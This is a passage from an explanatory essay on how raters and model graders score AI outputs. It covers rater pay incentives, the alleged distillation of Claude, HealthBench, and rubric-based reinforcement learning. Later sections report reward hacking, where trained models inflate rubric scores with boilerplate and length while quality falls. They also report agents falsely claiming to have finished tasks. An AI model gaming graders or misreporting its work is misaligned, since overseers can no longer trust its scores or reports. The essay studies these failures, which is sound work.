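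The supplier may therefore do better to set s to zero as well and pay a flat wage. This works if people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, as Holmström and Milgrom assume. That assumption seems fair for someone like Chiao, who took up the work because she wanted medical answers to be safe. When care and speed compete only partly for the same effort, the shift towards speed is smaller. In general, the harder one part of a job is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for the parts that compete with it.

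Grading fits this model well. Software can time a rater to the second, but care is hard to measure because the developer hires experts when it has no other way to recognise a good answer. Careful and hasty raters earn the same per hour under plain hourly pay, but hasty raters can earn more if there is a time limit or a fixed fee per task. One retail specialist told Dzieza that Mercor cut the time allowed for each task from 8 hours to 5 and then to 3.5. The table below uses those limits, but its other assumptions are invented: a careful rubric takes 8 hours, a hasty one takes 2, and the fee per task is $40 for each hour allowed.

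| Hours allowed | Fee per task | Hourly pay for careful work | Hourly pay for hasty work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $320 | $40.00 | $160 |
| 5 | $200 | $25.00 | $100 |
| 3.5 | $140 | $17.50 | $70 |

The fee is the same however long a task takes, so hasty work pays four times as much per hour as careful work at every limit. Each cut also makes it more likely that a careful rater could earn more elsewhere and will leave.

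Review is supposed to give raters the missing incentive to be careful. Suppose that, at the lowest fee, reviewers catch one rushed task in five, and the supplier then refuses to pay for it and removes the rater. Two hours of rushed work still bring in $112 on average, compared with $35 for two hours of careful work. The rater therefore earns more by rushing unless removal costs them more than $385 in future earnings. A rater on a steady project would lose far more than that, but might not if the project could end tomorrow. Katya's first project stopped after two days, and Mercor then cancelled it.

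Suppliers seem to use the threat of removal mostly to enforce speed. Chris, a television writer, told Dzieza that managers threatened to remove people who didn't finish tasks fast enough. Sometimes a colleague mentioned on Slack that a difficult task had run over the time limit, and by the next day that colleague was gone. Chris began switching off the timer while he read the instructions and finished overdue tasks unpaid. On the project Bianet describes, raters lost their pay for any task that ran over the limit.

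Unpaid work of this kind also makes the records of how fast people work inaccurate. If enough people work eight hours but record three and a half, the limit will look realistic, and a manager who trusts the records may lower the limit again.

Most of the evidence comes from interviews, and unhappy workers may be more willing to talk to a reporter. The suppliers say they need the software to record hours accurately and to stop cheating. The interviews show that workers are pressured to hurry, but they don't measure how much worse the rubrics became. Measuring that would require a blind comparison of rubrics written before and after a cut.

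### Raters who ask a chatbot

By cheating, suppliers mainly mean using AI, which all of them forbid. They sell verified human expertise, and models can deteriorate when they train on other models' output. Dzieza's retail specialist broke the rule after her limit fell to 3.5 hours. She turned off the monitoring software, gave her draft request to Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT, and asked them how to change it so they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded machine-written and, if so, make it sound more human.

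She was using AI to write a test, not to grade answers. There is less evidence about grading, and the best estimate of how common such shortcuts are comes from lower-paid crowdwork. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk site to summarise medical abstracts. They used keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The study was small, and experts paid $100 an hour may behave differently. But chatbot use is harder to detect in grading than in writing, because a score from 1 to 5 has no writing style to analyse.

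When a rater submits a chatbot's verdict as their own, the developer unknowingly gets a model's grade instead of a human's. This also makes the usual check on raters, how often they agree, less reliable. If many of them consult the same chatbot, they will agree more often even when it is wrong.

### When the graded party picks the grader

The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays a grader comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to choose and pay their own private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

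The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

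Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest people. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

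The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from plants no longer choosing their auditors. Much of it may have come from the repeat measurements and the pay for accuracy, both of which would have been difficult for a plant to impose on itself.

A factory owner wants a low reading whether or not it is true, but a developer that hires raters has a reason to want accurate grades, because training on flattering ones damages its own model. The supplier is more like the factory owner, since it produces the rubrics, pays the people who review them and gets paid when the client accepts them. So is a developer that wants a score to advertise, as with the leaderboard company Arena, which takes payments from developers whose models it ranks. For training data, a developer could do the equivalent of Gujarat's repeat measurements by separately hiring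 a reference panel to regrade a random sample of the supplier's work.

### Who controls the supplier

A developer's prompts and rubrics reveal what its model can't yet do and what it plans to teach the model next. Scale AI's ownership therefore became a problem in June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of the company for $14.3 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave because it was concerned that its strategy and technical work could leak to Meta. Google was not responding to a known leak. *Top 10 data annotators for AI labs*, a recruitment company's guide, says that Scale lost Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI "almost overnight". That is probably an oversimplification, since OpenAI told Bloomberg at the time that it had already been winding down its work with Scale.

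Mercor suffered a data breach at the end of March 2026. Attackers claimed to have taken four terabytes of data, according to ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor. Bianet reports that the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers. It is less clear how much of the developers' own material the attackers obtained. Mercor faced at least seven class actions within two weeks, according to Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Mercor called the claims speculative and said it would refute them in court.

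Suppliers also sell similar products to competing developers, including Chinese ones. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), that estimate covers all kinds of data labelling and came from two entrepreneurs who said they heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. ChinaTalk named nine suppliers with Chinese ties, but its evidence varied by supplier. The most specific claim, based on data ChinaTalk reviewed, is that Mercor sold software engineering environments to Alibaba.

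Forbes put the Chinese share of Mercor's revenue at about 2% for the second quarter of 2026. In December, Foody confirmed that Mercor has Chinese clients but put their share below 1%, according to Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. He denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, in answer to critics who included the founder of Micro1, a competing supplier. AfterQuery, a smaller company, depends far more on sales to Chinese clients. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) cites Forbes's figure that AfterQuery earns at least $50 million a year from Chinese laboratories, which ChinaTalk says is half of its revenue.

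Suppliers have a reason to sell each environment widely and soon, because extra copies cost almost nothing to sell and the environment loses value as models improve. ChinaTalk says that American developers may pay four or five times as much for exclusive rights. Even after an exclusive sale, the supplier's staff keep what they learned from building the environment. When an environment is resold, the later buyer saves the time that the first buyer spent finding errors in the rubric, and also takes on the first buyer's idea of a good answer.

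These products can improve a model considerably. Mercor says that after further training on 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists, Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, solved 27.29% of a separate set of 480 problems at the first attempt, up from 16.11%. Mercor published those numbers itself and doesn't say that Alibaba bought the tasks. In *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026), Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, argues that suppliers should have to choose between US government contracts and clients that the Pentagon links to China's military. Tencent, which Forbes names as a Surge customer, disputes being labelled this way.

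Whoever writes the raters' instructions has more direct control over the model. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on "woke"* (2025) describes internal training documents for the tutors who worked on xAI's chatbot, Grok. They told tutors to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in Grok's answers and listed social and political subjects that it should avoid unless a user raised them. Some tutors thought the training favoured right-wing views. The documents show what xAI asked for, but not how much these instructions changed Grok. OpenAI's researchers suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much because they had told raters to reward humility. xAI's tutors knew whose model they were judging, but a rater who sees only a code name would find it harder to recognise a political aim in a rubric or tell anyone about it.

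### The allegation that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader

A developer may also be able to get grades from a competitor's model without the competitor's consent. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of secretly using Claude to improve their own models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't offer commercially in China.

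Anthropic attributed over 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek. In some, Claude scored answers against a rubric and so, in Anthropic's account, worked as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Others were requests to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, or to produce versions of politically sensitive questions that would get past censorship. Anthropic didn't say how many of the 150,000 involved grading.

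Anthropic says that it has high confidence in the attribution and that it traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek through technical records, which it didn't publish. It also has an interest in the outcome, since it uses the campaigns to argue for restricting chip exports to China. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, found much of the online reaction sceptical. Commentators pointed to Anthropic's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits against the three laboratories at that point.

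Nathan Lambert, whose book on human feedback is discussed earlier, accepts that Anthropic has reason to be concerned but doubts that DeepSeek gained much. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he calls the 150,000 exchanges a small experiment, probably by a small team, with a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He also thinks it extremely unlikely that Claude graded a live training run, because DeepSeek spread its access across so many accounts. DeepSeek's exchanges were less than 1% of the total Anthropic reported, and even InstructGPT's last training stage, in 2022, needed scores for 256,000 answers.

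The number could still be large enough to train a reward model, however. Gao and colleagues trained each of theirs on fewer than 100,000 labelled pairs. If a large share of DeepSeek's exchanges were grades, it could have trained a reward model on them and then scored as many answers as it liked without using Claude again. Nothing Anthropic published shows that DeepSeek did this. Lambert also argues that copying answers matters less now that developers rely on large-scale reinforcement learning, because a model trained that way has to generate its own answers. Another company's model can still grade those answers.

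## HealthBench: doctors write the criteria and a model applies them

HealthBench tests how well language models answer health questions. Doctors decide what a good answer to each question should contain, and a model checks whether a given answer contains it. OpenAI released the test in 2025 along with its conversations, criteria and grading method, whereas most rubrics that experts write for AI developers stay private.

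### Dividing the work

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries worked with OpenAI on 5,000 conversations in 49 languages. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that the doctors wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and those with negative points describe faults.

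In an example from the documentation for Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a UK government version of the test, a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles and low blood sugar. An answer earns 7 points if it "provides safety monitoring instructions" and 6 if it addresses her fear of needles, and it loses 8 if it makes up clinical information. The example is probably invented, because its criteria have labels such as "diabetes" that HealthBench doesn't use, but real criteria have the same format.

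The grader receives the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. It judges each criterion separately and never rates the answer as a whole. OpenAI used its own GPT-4.1 as the grader. Testing one model on the whole benchmark takes about 48,562 of these decisions.

### Adding up the points

HealthBench divides the points an answer earns, after deductions, by the positive points available. Suppose a conversation has three criteria, worth +7, +5 and −6, and an answer meets the first and third. It has done one useful thing and committed the fault, so it scores

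(7 − 6) / (7 + 5) = 1/12 ≈ 0.08

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that also gives credit for avoiding faults. It divides by all the points at stake, positive and negative. The same answer avoids nothing, so it scores

7 / (7 + 5 + 6) = 7/18 ≈ 0.39

A blank answer scores 0 on HealthBench but 6/18, or about 0.33, under the second formula, because it does not contain the fault.

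If P is the total of the positive points, N the total of the fault points and H the HealthBench score, the second score is (P·H + N) / (P + N). The two formulas therefore always rank answers to a single conversation in the same order. They can still rank models differently by average score, because the second formula narrows the gaps between scores in conversations with many fault points.

Suppose a second conversation has only the +7 and +5 criteria. Model A is perfect in the first conversation but misses the +5 criterion in the second. Model B meets every positive criterion in both conversations but commits the fault in the first.

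| | HealthBench formula | Mahmoud formula |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, first conversation | 12/12 | 18/18 |
| Model A, second conversation | 7/12 | 7/12 |
| **Model A, average** | **0.79** | **0.79** |
| Model B, first conversation | 6/12 | 12/18 |
| Model B, second conversation | 12/12 | 12/12 |
| **Model B, average** | **0.75** | **0.83** |

Model A scores higher than Model B under HealthBench's formula but lower under the other one. Because of the fault, Model B loses half the marks for that conversation under HealthBench's formula and only a third under the other. That difference matters a lot if the fault is recommending a dangerous dose. The choice of formula did not affect Mahmoud and colleagues' own results, because every criterion in their datasets had a positive weight, which makes N zero and the two formulas identical.

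Both formulas let an answer make up for a fault with good points elsewhere. Some medical benchmarks are stricter. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, which has models work on 100 cases in simulated patient records and counts a case as a success only if the model passes every checkpoint. *ClinConsensus* has 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than a minimum number of them.

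### How closely the grader matches doctors

OpenAI also had doctors grade some answers, to check whether GPT-4.1 applied the criteria as doctors would. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed these grades in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The grades consist of 60,896 verdicts from 186 doctors on 29,511 cases, each of which pairs one answer with one criterion.

The doctors decided that the answer met the criterion 77% of the time, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with 77% of their verdicts. To avoid this problem, OpenAI used macro F1, which scores how accurately the grader identifies "met" and "not met" separately, then averages the two scores. The grader that always chose "met" would get about 0.44. GPT-4.1 got 0.709, and doctors compared with other doctors got between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. OpenAI reports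 that agreement ranges from 55% to 75%, both between the model and doctors and among doctors. These percentages seem to be macro F1 scores too, since the raw agreement rate is higher. Doctors gave conflicting verdicts on 22.5% of cases.

GPT-4.1 therefore matches a doctor about as well as another doctor does. This is decent evidence for the method, with two limits. First, 94.1% of the cases had only two doctors, so when they disagreed there was no majority to check the model against. Second, the comparison covers just 34 general criteria that OpenAI reused across many conversations. The tens of thousands of criteria that doctors wrote for individual conversations might be easier to apply, since many are probably more specific, but these data can't confirm that.

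Very little of the disagreement comes from some doctors being stricter than others. The doctor's identity accounts for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depends on the particular case or on chance. Borgohain and Mariathas also compared conversations that other doctors had labelled by type of uncertainty. The graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases when there was no uncertainty, 13.4% when medical knowledge itself was uncertain, and 28.0% when the conversation left out information or was ambiguous. If a parent asks about a fever without giving the child's age, for example, two doctors may assume different ages and grade the answer differently.

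Better-written conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, since these labels explain only about 3% of the variation. Some of the rest may come from individual doctors grading inconsistently. No doctor graded the same case twice, so the data can't distinguish a lasting difference of opinion from a verdict that would change the next day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had already classed as atypical and reached the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

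### How good the grader has to be

Once the criteria are written down, a cheap model might apply them as well as an expensive one. Lin (2026) tested this in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Six versions of two cheaper models answered the questions, and the same six graded all the answers. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the graders for only 0.2%. Graders from the most expensive tier gave almost the same scores as the cheaper ones.

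Lin then took twelve of the questions and removed parts of the rubric. Removing the detailed criteria but leaving the official answer made no measurable difference. Reliability, on a scale where 1 means the graders are interchangeable, went from 0.880 to 0.888. When Lin removed the official answer too, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by about 7 points out of 100. The title credits the rubric, but for these questions nearly all of the rubric's effect came from the official answer, which HealthBench's grader doesn't get.

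The study also had no human grades for comparison. Lin checked that blank answers got zero and official answers got nearly full marks. For answers between those extremes, the study mostly measures whether models agree with each other, and they could agree while making the same mistake.

Mahmoud and colleagues found much larger differences between graders. They had several models use rubrics to grade answers to 1,000 medical prompts, and compared each verdict with the majority vote of three frontier models. The figures below are percentages of all criteria.

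| Grader | Agreed with the majority | Credited wrongly | Rejected wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 37.1 | 1.0 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, comes within about two points of GPT-5. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B accepted so much that its verdicts are close to useless. A written standard doesn't seem to help much until the grader reaches a certain level of skill, and extra skill beyond that seems to add little. Lin's cheap graders were 2026 models and probably all above that level.

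The best way to present the rubric is less clear. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five automatic grading methods against expert grades on material that included school essays, biology answers and attempts to get harmful content out of a model. Giving the grader the whole rubric at once worked best, reducing the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse. In a small pilot, the best grader also matched non-expert humans at less than a thousandth of the cost, but the researchers still advise checking any such grader against experts in the field.

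RAND's result seems to count against HealthBench, which splits its rubrics into separate criteria. But Google Research found that, on health questions, yes-or-no criteria detected improvements in answers that rating scales missed, and automatic grades based on them followed human ratings more closely. The two results are compatible because the graders had different targets. RAND's graders had to reproduce an expert's overall score, which can depend on how an essay's parts fit together, and grading one part at a time misses that. HealthBench defines the score as the sum of the criterion scores, so splitting the rubric loses nothing relative to that sum, but the sum may be further from a doctor's judgment of the whole answer.

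Even a single yes-or-no question can be too hard for a model grader if the evidence is difficult to find. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,019 runs in which AI agents carried out tasks on computers and phones, with up to 100 steps per run. Three people judged whether each run had succeeded, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. Then 27 models answered the same question. The leading models did adequately overall, but on a subset of 284 hard runs the best got less than 70% right and the average was 52%, about the same as guessing. The most common mistake was to accept an agent's false claim that it had finished a task. The models relied more on the agent's account of what it had done than on the screenshots.

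Most of the hard runs had also divided the human judges, so 52% understates how well the models would do on ordinary runs. It is still far from Lin's results, and I think most of the difference comes from how much the written standard leaves to the grader. Comparing an exam answer with the official one takes little more than careful reading, but in a long computer task the grader has to work out what happened before it can apply the standard. HealthBench has criteria of both kinds. A grader can easily check whether an answer mentions the patient's fear of needles, but it needs medical knowledge to recognise invented clinical information. About a third of HealthBench's criteria concern accuracy.

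### What the list leaves out

Writing the criteria in advance lets people inspect the standard. A doctor who thinks a criterion is wrong can point to it, whereas InstructGPT's reward model gave each answer a single number with no reasons. Every answer to a question is also judged against the same list, so the standard doesn't shift as it might if doctors grew tired while grading thousands of answers. A surprising score can be traced to particular verdicts, which is what allowed Borgohain and Mariathas to study the disagreements.

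One drawback is that nothing outside the list affects the score. In the insulin example, the sample answer doesn't mention driving, although low blood sugar at the wheel can cause a crash. It still gets all 22 available points because no criterion covers driving. The doctors could add a broad criterion such as "omits an important safety warning", but the grader would then have to decide which warnings are important, even though the list was supposed to settle that. These gaps matter more if a developer trains a model on the score.

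A list of criteria can also go out of date. Borgohain and Mariathas mention a proposal to base criteria on published clinical guidelines, which have version numbers, instead of on individual experts' opinions. That would at least make clear which criteria to revisit when a guideline changes.

Lists of criteria also tend to favour long answers. Completeness makes up 39% of HealthBench's criteria, more than any other category, and an answer that includes more information has more chances to earn points. This may partly explain why doctors scored so low, even though doctors wrote the criteria. According to Inspect Evals, doctors writing answers without AI scored 0.13. Doctors who could work from answers by OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 0.48, and the models alone scored 0.49. As The Decoder notes, doctors don't normally write chatbot-style answers to medical questions. Their low score is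 good evidence that they don't write the kind of answer that earns points on HealthBench, but much weaker evidence that patients would be better off with the model.

### Whether the scores still separate models

When HealthBench was new, it separated models well. In an OpenAI chart of seven models available by mid-2025, scores ranged from 32% to 60% on the full set and from 0% to 32% on HealthBench Hard, a selection of 1,000 difficult conversations. But HealthBench Consensus, which uses only the 34 general criteria, was already of little use for ranking the models, because all seven scored between 83% and 93%.

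By the end of 2025, the full set was also less informative, at least about OpenAI's own models. In December, Inspect Evals ran 250 of the conversations with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. GPT-5.1, released in November, scored 0.502, and the older o3 scored 0.505. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored clearly lower, at 0.443 and 0.415.

These numbers can't be compared with OpenAI's, where o3 scored 0.60. On the Hard set the gap is reversed, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scoring 0.205 in the UK version and 0.02 in OpenAI's. The smaller sample can't explain a difference that big, so the change of grader is a likely cause. Inspect Evals had tried three graders and found no significant difference in how well they matched doctors, but two graders can make a similar number of mistakes and still produce quite different scores if one is more lenient.

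OpenAI has since introduced HealthBench Professional, which consists of 525 cases based on conversations that clinicians had with a model. *MDIA* (2026) says that OpenAI selected them from 15,079 conversations. The scores include an adjustment for length, and GPT-5.4 is the grader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these results for September 2026:

| Model | HealthBench Professional (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 |
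| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 |

The top few models have similar scores, and none is close to full marks. In the UK tests, 250 conversations gave a standard error of about 2 points. If scores vary as much from case to case here, 525 cases would give a standard error of about 1.4 points for each model and up to 2 points for the difference between two models. Astra's 11-point lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash would then be far too large to be due to chance, but its 2.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5 could easily be, especially since OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting.

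OpenAI also sells three of the products that the benchmark can be used to compare: the two GPT models in the table and ChatGPT for Clinicians, which had the best published score, 59.0%, when *MDIA* came out. The company owns the benchmark, supplies the grader and ran the tests of the Claude models. *MDIA* warns about this conflict of interest. A grader may also favour models from its own family. Regrading the same answers with another company's model would be an easy check, and having doctors regrade a sample would be a better one.

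## Training a model against a rubric grader

OpenAI built HealthBench to test finished models, but a developer can also use a rubric score as the reward in reinforcement learning. Researchers call this rubric-based reinforcement learning.

### From ten principles to a rubric for each prompt

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without using human labels of harm. The researchers chose about ten principles, in what they admit was a fairly ad hoc way, and called them a constitution. The assistant first criticised and rewrote its own answers using these principles, then learned to imitate the rewritten versions. Next it wrote pairs of answers to harmful requests, and a model chose the better answer in each pair according to one of the principles. The researchers trained a reward model on those choices,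 together with human choices about helpfulness, and used it for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels of harm.

A short list of principles for all requests can't specify what a good answer about insulin should contain. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025), a Scale AI study, therefore gave each prompt its own rubric. OpenAI models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, guided by a reference answer. In one version, GPT-4o-mini checked each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a listed pitfall 0.9. In another version, GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

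The single-score version worked best. Compared with training on a score from 1 to 10 given without a rubric, it improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench figure is less reliable because GPT-4o-mini also graded that test, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. Much of the gain also came from the reference answer. In a follow-up experiment, a model trained without a rubric or a reference answer scored 23.9% on HealthBench. Showing the grader the reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and turning that answer into a rubric raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics written by people did about as well, at 34.8%.

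The method has since spread to tasks that a program can check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) gives the example of rubrics that penalise bad reasoning steps in mathematics even when the final answer is right.

### How much new credit is false

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, including Gunjal, later tested whether a rising rubric score means better answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts in some runs and 19,806 science prompts in others. The rubrics came from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. For each subject, they used GPT-4o-mini as a weak training grader in one run and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one in another. On the untrained model's science answers, the weak grader agreed with the majority of a reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 76% of criteria, and the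 strong grader agreed on 92%.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers had the model answer 300 test prompts per subject. They picked out the criteria that the training grader credited now but hadn't credited at the previous check, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

For example, suppose the grader newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If all three panel models reject the first criterion and accept the others, the exploitation rate is 50%. If at least one panel model accepts the first criterion, the rate is zero. The measure therefore misses errors that only two of the three panel models detect.

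| Subject | Training grader | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed between 19% and 28% |

The 65% rate covers only new credits, so it doesn't mean that two thirds of the model's score was false. The rate can also rise because the model makes fewer real improvements. A model that gains 60 real credits and 40 false ones has a rate of 40%. If it later gains 20 real credits and 40 false ones, the rate is 67%.

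In the medical run with the weak grader, the model improved at first, then got slightly worse but kept most of its gains. The panel's score for the model rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. The model's HealthBench score, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. With the strong grader in training, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

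A test before training would hardly have predicted the difference in exploitation rates, which were 65% for GPT-4o-mini and about 20% for GPT-OSS-120B. On ordinary answers, the two graders differed only modestly in how well they agreed with medical experts, with macro F1 scores of 76.3 out of 100 for GPT-4o-mini and 80.2 for GPT-OSS-120B. The panel models scored between 79.7 and 80.9, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B, so when the panel rejects something that GPT-OSS-120B accepted, the panel may be wrong.

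The researchers did each training run only once, so nobody knows how much the rates would vary between runs. They also tried models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but only on medicine with the weak grader. The exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

### How graders give undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups. The descriptions leave out the medical content, so the details in these examples are invented:

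- **Partial credit counted as full credit (36.0% of cases).** A criterion asks for three warning signs with an explanation of each. The answer lists the signs without explaining them, and the grader accepts it.
- **Something implied counted as stated (34.6%).** A criterion asks the answer to recommend a blood test and give the reason. The answer only recommends the test, and the grader fills in the reason itself.
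- **A loose match counted as an exact one (29.4%).** A criterion asks for the fact that plasma increases more than red blood cells during pregnancy. The answer says that pregnancy affects the blood, and the grader accepts it because the topic is right.

The instructions told the grader to reject an answer that met only part of a criterion, so an unclear rule didn't cause the partial-credit errors. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. The researchers take this as a sign that the errors come from rubric grading in general and not from one model's weaknesses. That is plausible, though the same model described all the cases, which may have made them look more alike.

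### When the rubric itself is the problem

Even a grader that applies the rubric correctly can reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves something out. To look for this, the researchers compared answers from the medical model they had trained with the strong grader to the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when judging without it.

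They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training lowered the overall rating in all four runs. The strong grader reduced this drop by more than half in medicine and by about four fifths in science. Even in science, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model.

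Mahmoud and colleagues blame an imbalance in the rubrics. They had a model sort 12,956 criteria by what each one checks, and found that 90.2% of the total weight goes to criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format. Only 8.6% goes to criteria that reward avoiding errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can easily list facts that a good answer should include, but they can't list every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

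The trained model improved on the criteria that carried the most weight, which were those that reward content. By weight, it met 42.5% of these, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the criteria about avoiding faults, down from 51.6%. Its largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, where it rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The judges without the rubric nevertheless rated the trained model's answers as slightly less safe. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can meet such criteria by adding boilerplate, without real reasoning about safety.

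The average answer also grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778 and contained more false claims. The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with how well the model met the content criteria (−0.01), so the answers probably had more errors mostly because they made more claims.

That affects how to read the 78.4%, because the judges without the rubric still had written instructions. They were told to count false claims and give a correctness rating of about 5 for one or two errors and 3 for three or four. If 5% of claims are false, an answer with 20 claims has one error and gets a 5, while an answer with 60 claims has three errors and gets a 3. The judges also had to rate conciseness and relevance, and were told to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes. I think most patients would agree, but the result partly reflects a choice between a written standard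 that rewards extra content and one that penalises it. The researchers didn't have doctors compare the two models' answers.

The evidence that the rubrics' balance caused the decline is only correlational. The researchers followed the same prompts through eight stages of training, so differences between easy and hard prompts don't distort the result. But many things change as a model trains, and any two that grow steadily will be correlated. A better test, which Mahmoud and colleagues suggest as a next step, would be to train a second model on the same rubrics with more weight on faults.

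They also report weaker effects on HealthBench's prompts, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and say that this fits HealthBench's greater emphasis on avoiding faults. This is little support for their explanation, because the model had never trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so that emphasis can't have influenced its answers. Wang and colleagues come closer to showing cause and effect by planting known biases in a grader, in experiments the next section describes.

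### Knowing when to stop

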